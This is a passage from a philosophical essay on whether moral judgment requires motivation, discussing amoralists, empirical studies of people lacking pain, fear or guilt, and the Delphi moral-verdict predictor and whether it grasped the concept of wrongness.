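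Lenman answers that an atheist may think he interprets Scripture better than believers do, and may be right. Likewise, the woman may be claiming only that her neighbours' own principles about cruelty, properly applied, condemn eating lamb. He accepts that this reading works only while her disagreements are fairly small. But he argues that if she disagreed with everyone about nearly everything and didn't care either, we would no longer know what she was talking about, though we can make sense of much stranger moral views in people who act on them. He compares a man who sincerely believes that the gods are malevolent tadpoles, whom we would find weird but intelligible, with a man who offers this as an interpretation of St Paul.

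An externalist can explain the difference without saying that the amoralist means nothing. If a man goes hungry rather than eat anything yellow, and feels terrible when he finds he has swallowed some custard, his conduct shows that he thinks eating yellow food is wrong. With the amoralist we have only her words, so we have less evidence about what she thinks, but it doesn't follow that she thinks nothing. Lenman is more convincing when he says that Brink can't just insist that the amoralist is conceivable as he describes her, since that is exactly what the two sides dispute.

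### The blind speaker

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith gave internalists a better answer than Hare's, which was that amoralists are talking about other people's opinions. Smith says that at best they "try to make moral judgements but fail", a phrase Bromwich quotes. He used the example of colour to explain how someone could use a word correctly and still fail in this way.

He imagines a woman who has been blind from birth, but has always been attached to a machine that lets her feel through her skin when an object has the surface properties of a given colour. She uses colour words reliably. She calls the same things red as sighted people do, and the same properties of those things explain why she does so. But philosophers disagree about whether she has mastered the word "red". Some think that reliable use of this sort is enough, while others think that mastery also requires the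 capacity to have certain visual experiences in suitable conditions. Smith's argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Both sides of the dispute about colour agree that the blind woman uses "red" reliably.
2. So nobody can settle that dispute just by pointing out that she does.
3. The internalist makes a claim of the same form about moral words, that mastering them requires being motivated in suitable conditions.
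4. Both sides of the dispute about morality agree that amoralists can use "wrong" reliably.
5. So nobody can refute the internalist just by pointing out that they do.

An externalist who says that Patrick obviously makes moral judgments, because he applies moral words as well as anybody, begs the question by assuming that reliable use is enough for moral judgment.

This argument doesn't show that Patrick lacks moral concepts, and Smith needs a separate argument for that. Someone who thinks the blind woman has mastered "red" can also think Patrick has mastered "wrong". Even someone who thinks she hasn't mastered "red" could think he has mastered "wrong", because concepts may differ in what they require. For example, few people think you must have hallucinated to master "hallucinogenic".

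There are also reasons to think colour and morality differ here. Most people find out which things are red by looking, and without her machine the blind woman couldn't sort a basket of fruit by colour. By contrast, wanting to do right isn't obviously a way of finding out what is right. Patrick can weigh reasons as well as Edith could, but he doesn't act on his conclusions. Perhaps a person who doesn't care will look less hard for the answer, but he may still have the same concepts as someone who looks carefully.

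The comparison also fits some amoralists better than others. Bromwich describes Richard Joyce's example of Eugenie, a girl with a fine moral sense whom sadistic libertines corrupt. She still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but now the good repels her and the wicked attracts her. Bromwich doubts that anyone could have a basic desire to do evil as such. We can avoid that problem by supposing that the libertines only made Eugenie indifferent. She would then resemble the painter who went blind at forty more than someone blind from birth, and nobody thinks the painter stopped understanding "red" when she lost her sight. An internalist who says that Eugenie stopped understanding "wicked" when she became indifferent has to explain what she forgot.

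### Albert and the sofas

Bromwich tries to show, without relying on internalism, that someone can apply a concept correctly but not understand it. She takes an example from Tyler Burge. Albert applies the word "sofa" to the right objects, but he has come to think that sofas are works of art or religious artefacts. He admits that people have sat on a few of them, but thinks that most would collapse under any real weight. Because Albert denies something essential about sofas, Bromwich concludes that he doesn't understand the concept. If Albert can use "sofa" correctly without understanding it, the amoralist's accurate use of "wrong" doesn't prove that she understands that concept.

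Bromwich is right that someone can use a word accurately without understanding it. But the internalist also needs Patrick's judgment not to be genuine, and Albert's case seems to count against that. When Albert says that sofas aren't for sitting on, we take him to have a false belief about sofas, and so to have the concept, like the man with arthritis. If the amoralist is like Albert, then the amoralist has moral beliefs and misunderstands something about them. Bromwich also concedes that the cases differ, because the amoralist may say only sensible things about morality.

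This leaves the question of why a failure to be motivated should count as a failure of judgment. Bromwich answers that internalists can appeal to further theories, for example that moral judgments are states like desires, or that some beliefs motivate people without a desire. Neither theory follows from internalism, so relying on one needn't be circular. But the strength of the case against the amoralist then depends on the strength of that theory.

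### Who bears the burden of proof

Svavarsdóttir argues that internalists have more to prove than externalists do. She asks us to treat Patrick's behaviour as an observation to be explained. He may be insincere, he may have a motive too weak to show, or he may make a sincere judgment and not care. Internalists exclude the last explanation before looking at the evidence. As Wallace (2001) explains in a symposium on her paper, she holds that anyone who excludes an explanation that isn't obviously defective has to justify doing so. Internalists can't do this by saying that moral concepts require motivation, because that is the claim in dispute. She adds that reading Patrick's words in inverted commas is a less natural interpretation.

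Bromwich replies with Patrick's twin sister, Patricia, who agrees that she ought to help and then does. Bromwich says that externalists exclude the explanation that Patricia's judgment was bound to motivate her. This reply seems weaker than the argument it answers, because externalists deny that a moral judgment *must* bring a motive but needn't deny that Patricia's did. Svavarsdóttir's argument is therefore a reasonable objection to internalists who say that amoralists are impossible. Smith's comparison doesn't remove the objection, since the comparison shows only that Patrick's skill with words isn't decisive.

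Smith does have a positive argument against externalism, which concerns people who change their minds. Suppose a good woman becomes convinced that she ought to give more to famine relief. She will normally come to want to give more, and if she is later convinced of the opposite, the desire will fade. Smith thinks an externalist can explain why her motives follow her judgments so reliably only by saying that she has a basic desire to do whatever is right, as such. He calls this a fetish, because good people care about the hungry and about honesty, not about rightness in general.

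Svavarsdóttir accepts the desire to be moral but denies that it is a fetish. A person can have it and also care directly about the hungry, and someone who starts giving out of duty may come to care about the people she helps. This seems realistic. Other externalists object that "good people" is ambiguous. It might mean people who care about the right things, or people who reliably try to do what they judge right. Jaffro suggests that Smith may have the same problem. Smith ties rightness to what fully rational agents would want. Jaffro argues that if being fully rational includes being moral, then Smith's link between judgment and motive amounts to saying that we would be motivated if we were moral.

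Wallace keeps part of internalism without denying that Patrick exists. He separates the judgment that an act is morally required from the judgment that there is a reason to do it. Someone in mid-career may have good reason to save for retirement and not accept that she has. If she doesn't save, she is imprudent, but she isn't irrational unless she thinks she should. Patrick may likewise accept that he is obliged to help without accepting that this counts in favour of doing it. On Wallace's view he makes a genuine moral judgment, and what he doesn't make is a further judgment about his reasons. The views differ about Patrick and about the depressed mother, if we suppose that neither has any motive to do the thing in question:

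| View | Patrick | The depressed mother |
|---|---|---|
| Weak internalism (Lenman) | Does not genuinely judge that he ought to help | Does not genuinely judge that she ought to feed the baby, unless she at least wishes she wanted to |
| Internalism with an exception for irrationality (Smith) | Tries to make the judgment and fails, unless he is irrational | Makes the judgment and is practically irrational |
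| Wallace's view | Makes the judgment, but does not accept that it gives him a reason | Makes the judgment, accepts the reason and is irrational |
| Externalism | Makes the judgment and lacks the desire to act on it | Makes the judgment and lacks the desire to act on it |

Wallace allows that someone would be missing something if he saw no reason to be moral and had no idea that this was unusual. But he thinks the missing thing may be a fact about how people use morality, not part of the concept. Patrick isn't missing even that, because he knows what Virginia expects him to do.

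### A planet of amoralists

Lenman thinks an amoralist seems possible only because we picture her among people who care. He imagines a planet called Amorality, whose inhabitants are better than we are at discovering moral facts but have no interest in acting on them. Their universities have morality departments, where moral scientists record the facts as astronomers record distant stars. He finds the story preposterous, and says it shouldn't be if externalism is true.

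An inverted-commas reading can't make sense of these scientists, because using a word in inverted commas depends on someone using it without them. If everyone on the planet meant by "good" only what the others consider good, they would mean what the others think the others consider good, and so on forever.

Lenman considers the possibility that the aliens' records are extremely useful to us, and compares this with a case about food. Suppose the aliens don't eat, but out of pure curiosity they study a property that happens to belong to exactly the substances we find delicious. Our chefs would be delighted with the results. But Lenman says the aliens were not studying deliciousness, because it isn't one of their concepts. We could recognise the property as deliciousness only because of our own responses to food.

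An externalist could explain why the planet seems absurd by saying that moral facts concern a creature's own flourishing, so any real creature would be bound to care about them. Lenman replies that a lone amoralist should then seem just as absurd, which would undermine Brink's argument. But Blaiklock's distinction between generating a concept and acquiring one gives the externalist a better explanation. A community in which nobody cared how anyone behaved would have had no use for the concept of wrongness and would never have come up with it. One indifferent person in a community like ours can still learn the concept from the others, as Nordby learned "red" from people who could see it.

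Lenman would answer that the amoralist learns only the inverted-commas use. But a concept learned from other people need not be about those people. The woman with the colour meter can say that everyone in the room is wrong about the colour of a cloth because the lamp is tinted, and she may be right. She learned "red" from people who see it, but she is talking about the cloth. The amoralist who condemns her neighbours' dinner seems to be in the same position. So the planet example gives good reason to think that some people must respond to wrongness if anyone is to have the concept, but much weaker reason to think that everyone who has the concept must.

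### Asking ordinary speakers

Bromwich says the appeal to amoralists has become more popular with the rise of experimental philosophy, in which philosophers test claims about what people ordinarily think by asking them. If most people who read Patrick's story said he believes he ought to help, that would be some evidence against an internalist who claims to describe our ordinary concept.

Readers' judgments about Patrick would not be decisive, and they would depend a good deal on the wording. Readers might say that Patrick "believes" he ought to help but deny that he "really understands" why it matters. They might take his agreement with Virginia to be about what people expect, as Hare would. Unless the story rules it out, they might also assume that he has some faint inclination to help, and an internalist could then agree with them. Judgments about the blind woman face the same difficulty,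 since Peacocke's defenders could attribute favourable ones to generous reporting. Ball gives such reports more weight, but only as a guide to which concepts people have. So answers in Patrick's favour would support the claim that he *has* the concept of obligation more strongly than the claim that he has mastered it.

Michael Smith once treated himself as a representative ordinary speaker, and inferred that philosophers who analysed moral concepts differently must be wrong about the concepts they themselves used. Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he expects less from facts about ordinary usage and allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he had imagined. If it is, some people may use "wrong" for a concept that requires motivation and others for one that doesn't, and Patrick could have one and lack the other.

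Smith still thinks that moral judgment and motivation are necessarily connected in some way, but he no longer relies mainly on what ordinary speakers mean. He asks whether anyone who can grasp the basic structure of the world could form moral concepts as he analyses them, which no questionnaire could settle. He thinks that structure includes agents, who can know what the world is like and act to satisfy their desires in it. If he is right, Patrick could work out moral concepts by reflecting on what it is to be an agent, without first having felt guilt or learned the word "wrong" from people who had.

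## People who lack pain, fear or moral feeling

Philosophers stipulate what Patrick, Edith and Irene can do, but researchers can test real people who resemble them. A few people have felt no physical pain since birth, a woman known as SM feels little or no fear, and some offenders seem to feel hardly any guilt or pity. Researchers have asked such people to judge what is painful, frightening or wrong, and have compared their answers with other people's.

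### Judging other people's pain

"Painful" is a very plausible example of a response-dependent concept, since an injury is painful if and only if it would cause pain in people whose nerves work normally. People with congenital insensitivity to pain have to apply this concept without feeling pain themselves. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested how well they do it.

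The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the experiment, describes the 12 patients. They had a rare inherited disease of the small nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals. None of them grimaced or pulled away when the experimenters pricked, pinched and pressed their limbs and faces, or exposed their skin to temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. The patients and a large group of controls then judged other people's pain in three tests:

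| What participants judged | What they had to go on | Patients compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions such as "I get a tooth drilled without a pain killer" | Words | No difference |
| Faces of people in pain | Expressions | Very similar |
| Video clips of accidents, such as a skateboarder falling on his back | The accident, with no visible or audible sign of pain | Lower ratings, which varied more from person to person |

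The patients did as well as anyone when they could rely on what other people say and show. Everyone hears that dentists' drills hurt, and the item about the tooth even mentions a painkiller. With the clips, they had to judge the pain from the fall itself, and they tended to underestimate it. The clips also upset them less than they upset the controls. People born blind matched the sighted in judging whether two invented gems would share a colour, but they didn't have to predict how either gem would look, whereas the patients had to predict how much each fall would hurt.

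Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about sharing other people's feelings predicted others' pain better, giving higher ratings for both faces and accidents. Among the controls, these scores made no difference to the ratings. Presumably the controls could draw on their own memories of falls, while the patients depended on how readily they shared the other person's feelings. Danziger and colleagues conclude that a person can recognise and care about others' pain without normal experience of it, but may greatly underestimate it when there are no emotional cues.

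Danziger's team later scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 healthy people as they watched videos of injuries and pained faces. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that the videos activated the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex in both groups. Many researchers had thought that people use these regions to simulate the pain they see, but the patients had no experience of pain to simulate. Danziger's team suggests that the regions process how upsetting a sight is. The regions are also active in grief and social exclusion, so the patients may have drawn on those experiences, using what Blaiklock calls dramatic imagination. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions that the regions may instead respond to anything that stands out, or that the brains of people who never feel pain may develop differently.

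The condition may not rule out pain altogether. *tension type headache as unique pain* (2009) describes a patient whose only experience of physical pain was a headache connected with grief over a death. The nerves that normally signal injury didn't work, but the patient's brain could still produce pain. In this respect the patient was more like Mary, whose brain could always have produced an experience of red, than like Nordby.

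*The Stuff of Superheroes* describes Paul, who has never felt any pain. As a child he broke his own fingers because his parents wouldn't give him a snack before dinner. He finds it hard to show empathy and says, "It is hard understanding pain when you don't feel it yourself." The narrator adds that Paul has no concept of what pain is. Danziger's results make this claim look too strong, at least for people like his patients. Someone who knows which events hurt and recognises pain in a face has some concept of pain, though he may apply it badly to injuries nobody has described to him.

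### SM and fear

Urbach-Wiethe disease damaged SM's amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain. At 44, she had normal IQ, memory and language. In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) describe their attempts to frighten her.

Researchers took one woman to an exotic pet shop, although she had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. She held a snake for over three minutes and said, "This is so cool!" She asked 15 times to touch one of the larger snakes, which an employee had told her could bite, and somebody had to stop her touching a tarantula. She never rated her fear above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. At a Halloween haunted house, she led a group of strangers down the dark corridors and poked one of the monsters in the head. She rated her fear at 0 throughout but said she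 was excited, as if on a rollercoaster. She felt little or no fear during ten clips from frightening films, while other clips made her laugh or shout with disgust.

She also kept an electronic diary for three months, rating her feelings on 50 terms at random moments. In 156 entries, she consistently gave the lowest possible rating to only six terms: afraid, scared, fearful, nervous, guilty and ashamed. The last two are surprising, because Feinstein and colleagues argue that fear is the one basic emotion she lacks. But they collected no diaries from healthy people, who may also seldom feel guilty at a random moment.

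SM seems to be the nearest real counterpart to Irene, because she could classify things as scary without being scared by them. She remarked that most people would probably find the horror films scary, and Feinstein and colleagues take this as evidence that she understands the concept of fear. This is fairly weak evidence, because anyone who knows what horror films are for can predict that they scare people. A test modeled on Danziger's accident clips, showing frightening situations without ominous music or monsters, would be more informative.

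She may know which things frighten people and still have a poor idea of what being frightened involves. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, she could not identify fear in photographs of faces. She couldn't draw a frightened face either, though she could draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted ones. *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress*, a chapter in a university textbook, reproduces results in which she rated fear, anger and disgust as much less arousing than other people did.

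The pain patients could read pain in faces without ever having felt it, so lacking a feeling doesn't by itself explain why SM can't read fear. Researchers have suggested that people with her kind of damage fail to use the information about threats in other people's eyes, which would make her difficulty with faces partly one of perception. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* reports that about half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear normally. People whose damage came later in life tend to be among them, which led Adolphs and others to propose that the amygdala is needed to acquire knowledge about such emotions but not to retrieve it afterwards. SM's damage came very early, but if they are right, someone who lost her amygdala at forty would resemble the painter who went blind at that age.

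SM also has great difficulty noticing danger as it approaches. Attackers have held her up at knifepoint and gunpoint, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She remembers being upset and angry on these occasions but not afraid. She knew that the tarantula was dangerous, so she has the concept of danger, but in the street she needs to apply it before she has time to reason. This supports the suggestion that fear helps people notice threats.

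SM's lack of fear may have limits. Feinstein and colleagues predicted that signals from inside the body, such as the pain of a heart attack, could cause fear or panic without the amygdala, and Nature (2013) reported on their later work on such a response. In the same article, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux cautions that there is very little evidence that the amygdala generates the conscious experience of fear.

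### Psychopathy and two kinds of rule

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves reduced feeling, including less guilt and pity, and often immoral behaviour. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* compares people with psychopathy to patients with amygdala damage. Both groups startle less, learn less from unpleasant experiences, and are worse at recognising fear in faces. Yet SM has never been convicted of a crime, and has mostly been a victim of crime. So a lack of fear doesn't by itself explain psychopathic behaviour.

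The best-known evidence that psychopaths lack moral concepts comes from a test based on Elliot Turiel's work with children. From about the age of three, children treat hitting someone differently from interrupting in class. They think hitting is more serious and would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that interrupting would then be fine and other schools could have different rules about it. Psychologists call rules against acts like hitting "moral" and those against acts like interrupting "conventional".

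In 1995 James Blair told psychopaths and non-psychopaths stories about moral and conventional violations. He asked whether each act was permissible, how serious it was, and whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. The non-psychopaths answered differently for the two kinds of violation on all three questions, while the psychopaths made no significant distinction on any of them. Many philosophers and psychologists concluded that psychopaths don't make genuine moral judgments. On this reading, a psychopath uses "wrong" only in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to mean what other people call wrong.

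Eggers gives several reasons for doubt. In a second experiment, Blair's psychopaths rated moral violations as more serious than conventional ones, though they still made no distinction on the other two questions. Blair's psychopaths also said that interrupting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas we would expect people who don't grasp moral authority to make the opposite mistake and treat hitting as a mere breach of etiquette.

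Blair's participants may have made that mistake because they wanted to make a good impression, and they were free to rate every act as very bad. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, therefore gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a forced choice. The prisoners had to separate moral violations from conventional ones, so condemning everything no longer helped. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but some components of the score did, as did factors such as IQ. Aharoni and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

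The new task removes a reason to cheat, but it may also be easier for someone who has only borrowed the concept. Blair asked participants whether they themselves thought an act would be wrong if the teacher allowed it. To sort acts into two groups, a participant may need to know only which ones other people regard as moral wrongs. A good score is therefore strong evidence that the prisoner has moral knowledge in the sense in which Edith had it on her drug, but weaker evidence that he judges the acts to be wrong himself.

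The task may not measure moral judgment very well. Neil Levy argues in *Psychopaths and blame* that its criteria do not always occur together. Pinching someone causes harm, but parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour is probably worse. A boxer can waive his right not to be punched, yet the rule against punching people is still moral. Someone who believes that wrongness depends on God's commands denies that moral rules are independent of authority, but surely has moral concepts.

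*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports on 102 students who read ten moral dilemmas and answered, for each, whether it was acceptable to do something harmful for a greater benefit and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. That is roughly what an externalist would expect of someone like Patrick. But these were students' answers to a questionnaire, and a student who scores high on psychopathic traits may still feel plenty of guilt.

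The 2024 review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes research that tried to distinguish ignorance of social standards from disagreement with them. Online participants said either whether they themselves found an act acceptable or whether society would. If people high in psychopathy differed from others only because they misunderstood society's standards, psychopathy scores should have been related to both sets of answers in the same way. The results suggest that these people differ both in what they think society accepts and in what they themselves find acceptable.

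People high in psychopathy may also reach ordinary moral judgments in a different way. According to *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, brain imaging suggests that people low in psychopathy rely more on emotional processes centred on the amygdala, while those high in it rely more on abstract reasoning and general knowledge. Such reasoning resembles how Nordby worked out that dark glass was usually blue. The imaging doesn't show which concept they are using, because the researchers infer how people reach their judgments from which parts of the brain are active, and people can apply the same concept in different ways.

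### Damage to the front of the brain

Some people behave much like psychopaths after an injury to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, whose personality changed after an iron bar went through his skull. Patients injured as adults often still know social and moral rules, but their conduct deteriorates, so they look like real amoralists.

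An internalist need not accept this. Knowing the rules is not the same as judging an act wrong, and Eggers complains that Antonio Damasio and other researchers fail to separate patients' judgments from their decisions about what to do. The patients also had decades of ordinary feeling before their injuries. Their cases may show that a person can keep using moral concepts after losing much of the feeling, but they can't show that someone could acquire the concepts without it.

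In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two patients whose brains were injured before they could have learned moral rules. Both stole and were violent, and both judged social dilemmas purely from their own point of view. Eggers thinks this is the strongest apparent evidence that moral judgment requires emotion, since almost everyone agrees that moral judgment requires some impartiality. But there were only two patients, and they also had trouble planning, reasoning about social situations and learning from consequences. They seem either never to have learned the rules or to have been unable to recall them when it mattered. So we can't tell whether they lacked moral judgment because they lacked feelings or because they had trouble learning and reasoning.

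### Whether moral judgment needs emotion

Jesse Prinz thinks these patients, taken together, show that people without certain emotions can't make moral judgments. Hanno Sauer draws a similar conclusion about psychopaths and some of the brain-injured patients. Shaun Nichols also relies heavily on the moral/conventional distinction in his account of morality in *Sentimental Rules* (2004).

Eggers's most interesting argument is that answers to Blair's questions can't prove that psychopaths make no moral judgments. Someone who says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it seems to be making a moral judgment. The psychopaths answered the same questions, so their answers look like moral judgments too, even if odd ones. Prinz could reply that psychopaths don't mean what other people mean by "wrong", but the experiment was supposed to show that. Their odd use of "wrong" doesn't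 settle whether they have mastered the word, just as accurate use of "red" couldn't settle whether Smith's blind speaker had mastered that word.

Eggers adds that people who think moral judgments are ordinary beliefs should also expect emotional deficits to affect those judgments. To apply a rule against hurting people, you have to know what hurts. For example, a patient like Danziger's who underestimates how much a fall hurts may think that pushing someone over is less wrong than it is, even though he fully understands "wrong".

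Prinz and Sauer also claim that emotions are sufficient for moral judgment. Their best-known evidence is Jonathan Haidt's work on "moral dumbfounding", in which students read about a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, who have sex once, using two forms of contraception. Many students insisted that this was wrong even when they could no longer say why. Eggers replies that some of them may still have had reasons. When the interviewer told one student that Julie couldn't get pregnant, the student answered that the safest sex is abstinence, which suggests they still thought the risk mattered. Others may have stuck to their answers out of embarrassment. Later researchers found that true dumbfounding is rare, and experiments in which disgust made people's moral judgments harsher have often failed to replicate.

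Even if emotions change people's judgments, it doesn't follow that the judgments are emotions. Fear of flying can make someone overestimate the chance of a crash, but the estimate is still a belief. Eggers himself thinks that moral judgments are beliefs about which desires are justified, and that people use their feelings as evidence when they form them. On this view, a person with little guilt or pity can make moral judgments, but has less evidence for them. Danziger's results suggest that such a person is likely to do well at judging wrongs that people often talk about, and worse at judging new ones.

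## A model trained to predict moral verdicts

People who have never felt pain can judge quite well which injuries hurt, as long as they can go by what others say. Delphi, a computer program that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put online in 2021, had only other people's words to go by. Anybody could type in an act and get back a verdict such as "It's wrong" or "It's okay". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the public sent it over four million queries. Delphi is a clear example of a verdict predictor, a system that produces moral verdicts by predicting how people would judge.

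### How Delphi worked

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a dataset of 1.7 million moral judgments (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*). Most of the people who made these judgments were educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Many of the situations they judged came from Reddit, including a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

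The researchers took existing collections and used templates to generate more examples from them, so the 1.7 million examples are not all separate opinions. For instance, they reversed an existing rule, "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", to get "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and paired the reversed rule with the answer "no, it is kind". They also turned statements into questions and varied the punctuation.

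The program started from T5, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, in a version that had already had extra training on questions about everyday life. The extra training mattered because nobody can judge whether to let a child touch a socket with a coin without knowing about electric shocks. Jiang and colleagues then trained it on three tasks:

- *Free-form.* Delphi received a description of an act, labelled it good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and added a short phrase such as "It's rude".
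- *Yes/no.* It received a statement such as "women cannot be scientists", predicted whether society in general agrees, and added a phrase such as "No, women can".
- *Relative.* It received two acts and picked the more acceptable one. One pair was stabbing someone "with a cheeseburger" and stabbing someone "over a cheeseburger".

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, presume that the training followed the standard method, which adjusts the model's numbers to make this sum as large as possible:

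Σ log p(j | s)

Here s is a situation, j is the judgment a person gave about it, and p(j | s) is the probability that the model assigns to that judgment. The sum rises when the model gives a higher probability to the answers people gave. A model that did this perfectly would give each answer a probability equal to its share in a poll of the same population. So Delphi's output "It's wrong" was roughly a forecast of the most common answer if such a poll were held.

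Delphi's answers matched crowdworkers' judgments on 92.8 per cent of cases that were not in its training data, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3 and 79.5 per cent for GPT-4 when neither was given examples. But GPT-3's score rose to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included some examples, so part of Delphi's lead probably came from being trained on how these particular people tended to answer.

Delphi also adjusted its verdicts to context. It labelled killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with added context of this kind. The added details always moved Delphi's verdicts in the same direction as people's, and by a similar amount in 74.5 per cent of cases.

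Delphi made some mistakes that people rarely make. It called practising the drums "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30. It called torturing a cat in secret "cruel", but torturing one "if others don't see it" "okay". Genocide was "wrong", but "okay" if it created jobs. According to Nautilus, "becoming a robot" was "bad" while "becoming a cyborg" was "acceptable". Delphi also called it normal to eat with your left hand in India, where many people find this offensive. It failed to affirm 1.3 per cent of about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and it did worst on statements about the poor and the homeless. When the researchers reworded the statements to say that people *should* have these rights, the figure fell to 0.2 per cent.

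### Reporting verdicts and giving them

Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a model of *descriptive* ethics, which records what people believe about morality. Talat and colleagues objected that it was doing *normative* ethics, which is about how people ought to act. They argue that judging an act wrong is prescriptive, so a program that outputs such judgments for any act typed into it can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. They add that the average of many people's judgments can't replace the debate through which people form and revise their moral views.

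In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues distinguish "people think abandoning babies is bad" from "abandoning babies is bad". They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral opinions since 1981 without endorsing them. They say that a further argument would be needed to show that anyone should agree with the most common opinion, and they don't offer one.

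Comparing Delphi to a survey accurately describes how it learned, but not what users saw. A survey gives the percentage of respondents who disapprove of something, while Delphi answered "It's bad", with no mention of whose opinion this was. Jiang and colleagues also corrected for some opinions, counting it as bias whenever Delphi failed to affirm a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, although an accurate survey of a prejudiced population would contain the same failures. They acknowledge that this part of their evaluation was prescriptive.

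Talat and colleagues also point out that many of Delphi's verdicts weren't moral ones. Delphi called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", though few people would call it unethical. Jiang and colleagues mixed moral and social rules deliberately, because they side with psychologists who deny any coherent distinction between the two. Researchers who accept Blair's test of psychopaths take the ability to make that distinction as a sign of having moral concepts. Delphi made it only through its choice of words, as when it called throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meatball "rude".

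Delphi is now mainly of historical interest. Its developers replaced it in the public demonstration with Delphi+, for which crowdworkers had corrected the answers to 78,131 of the public's queries. They also built Delphi-HYBRID. Given "mass genocide for greater good", it broke the phrase into parts, collected Delphi's verdict on each, and added verdicts from rules such as "do not kill", which came from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It then discarded the verdicts that fitted worst with the rest and gave a negative answer. Delphi-HYBRID did 3.7 per cent better than Delphi on strongly charged queries designed to trip it up, but 2 per cent worse at matching the Norm Bank. Since then, researchers have mostly studied the moral answers of general-purpose language models, which were not built specifically to predict moral verdicts.

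### Whether Delphi had the concept of wrongness

On Ball's view, Delphi may have had the concept deferentially, like the man with arthritis, because it picked up "wrong" from people who had the concept. The best reply is that Delphi never deferred to anyone. The patient took back his claim when the doctor corrected him, but a user who told Delphi it was mistaken about the cat changed nothing, because its training was over. Ball's side could say that the work on Delphi+ was a kind of correction, but a dictionary also improves from one edition to the next without deferring to its editors.

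A condition for "wrong" modelled on Peacocke's condition for "and" might require a thinker to find it compelling that an act is wrong when she learns that it causes great suffering for fun, and to judge it wrong *because of* the suffering. Delphi seems to fail this condition, since it answered badly about torturing a cat when others don't see it, though the cat suffers just as much. Its correct answers then resemble Nordby's recital of the picture book, which matched the page until he turned two at once. However, the condition is about dispositions, which don't always show themselves. Delphi's verdicts moved in the right direction in all 259 of the situations with added context, so it would be hasty to conclude from one bad answer that suffering made no difference to them.

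Delphi does worse if having the concept depends on feeling. Oliver-Skuse's condition, applied to "wrong", would require guilt or indignation to rationally compel a thinker to judge that an act was wrong. Delphi produced its labels from text alone, and nothing about how it worked suggests that it ever felt indignant. So it fails the condition, as Data the android does. The best reply is that the condition may not apply to "wrong", because people can also check whether an act is wrong by weighing reasons, as Edith could with her drug. This reply doesn't cover "It's disgusting", another of Delphi's answers.

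Hare's inverted-commas reading seems to fit Delphi better than it fits any amoralist. On this reading, "It's wrong" in Delphi's output meant only "people call this wrong", or more exactly "American crowdworkers would call this wrong". Delphi's training method and the comparison with a survey both support this. The best reply is that how a system learned a word doesn't settle what the word means. The crowdworkers mostly answered whether acts were bad, not whether other people thought so, and Delphi learned to reproduce their answers. Besides, to mean "what people call wrong", a speaker needs a concept of other people and their opinions, and it is unclear whether Delphi had one. Delphi may have been more like a photocopier than like Hare's speaker. A photocopy of a page against slavery is about slavery, not about the writer's opinions.

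Some philosophers think that having a concept is only a matter of its inferential role, meaning the inferences a thinker draws to and from it. On this view Delphi's lack of feeling doesn't matter, but its inconsistency matters a great deal. Anyone who accepts that genocide is wrong and that new jobs don't come close to making up for it should infer that genocide is wrong even if it creates jobs. Delphi also gave no explanations, so it lacked most of the abilities on Hills's list for moral understanding. A defender of Delphi could reply that inferential roles come in degrees and that people are inconsistent too. The man with arthritis made a bad inference about his thigh, but his other inferences about arthritis were normal, and he could see why the doctor's correction mattered. Delphi's inferences weren't normal in this way, and it couldn't see why a correction mattered, so this view gives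 it only a little more credit than Oliver-Skuse's, which requires indignation. A system that explained its verdicts and kept them consistent would do much better on the inferential view but would still lack the indignation that Oliver-Skuse requires.

### When the panel is misled

A predictor's score for matching people doesn't settle what it is tracking. The following example shows why, and all its numbers are invented.

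Suppose that a panel judges 100 acts by nurses and that a predictor agrees with the panel on 95 of them. In ten of the cases where they agree, a nurse gives a patient the right medicine with the patient's consent, and both the panel and the predictor answer "not wrong". Then somebody falsely tells the panel that these ten patients had refused the medicine. The panel now answers "wrong" in all ten cases. The predictor receives the truth about the patients and also a record of what the panel heard. Its new answers depend on what it tracks:

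| What the predictor tracks | Its answer in the ten cases | Agreement with the misled panel |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's actual reactions | Wrong | 95 of 100 |
| The reactions the panel would have under good conditions | Not wrong | 85 of 100 |
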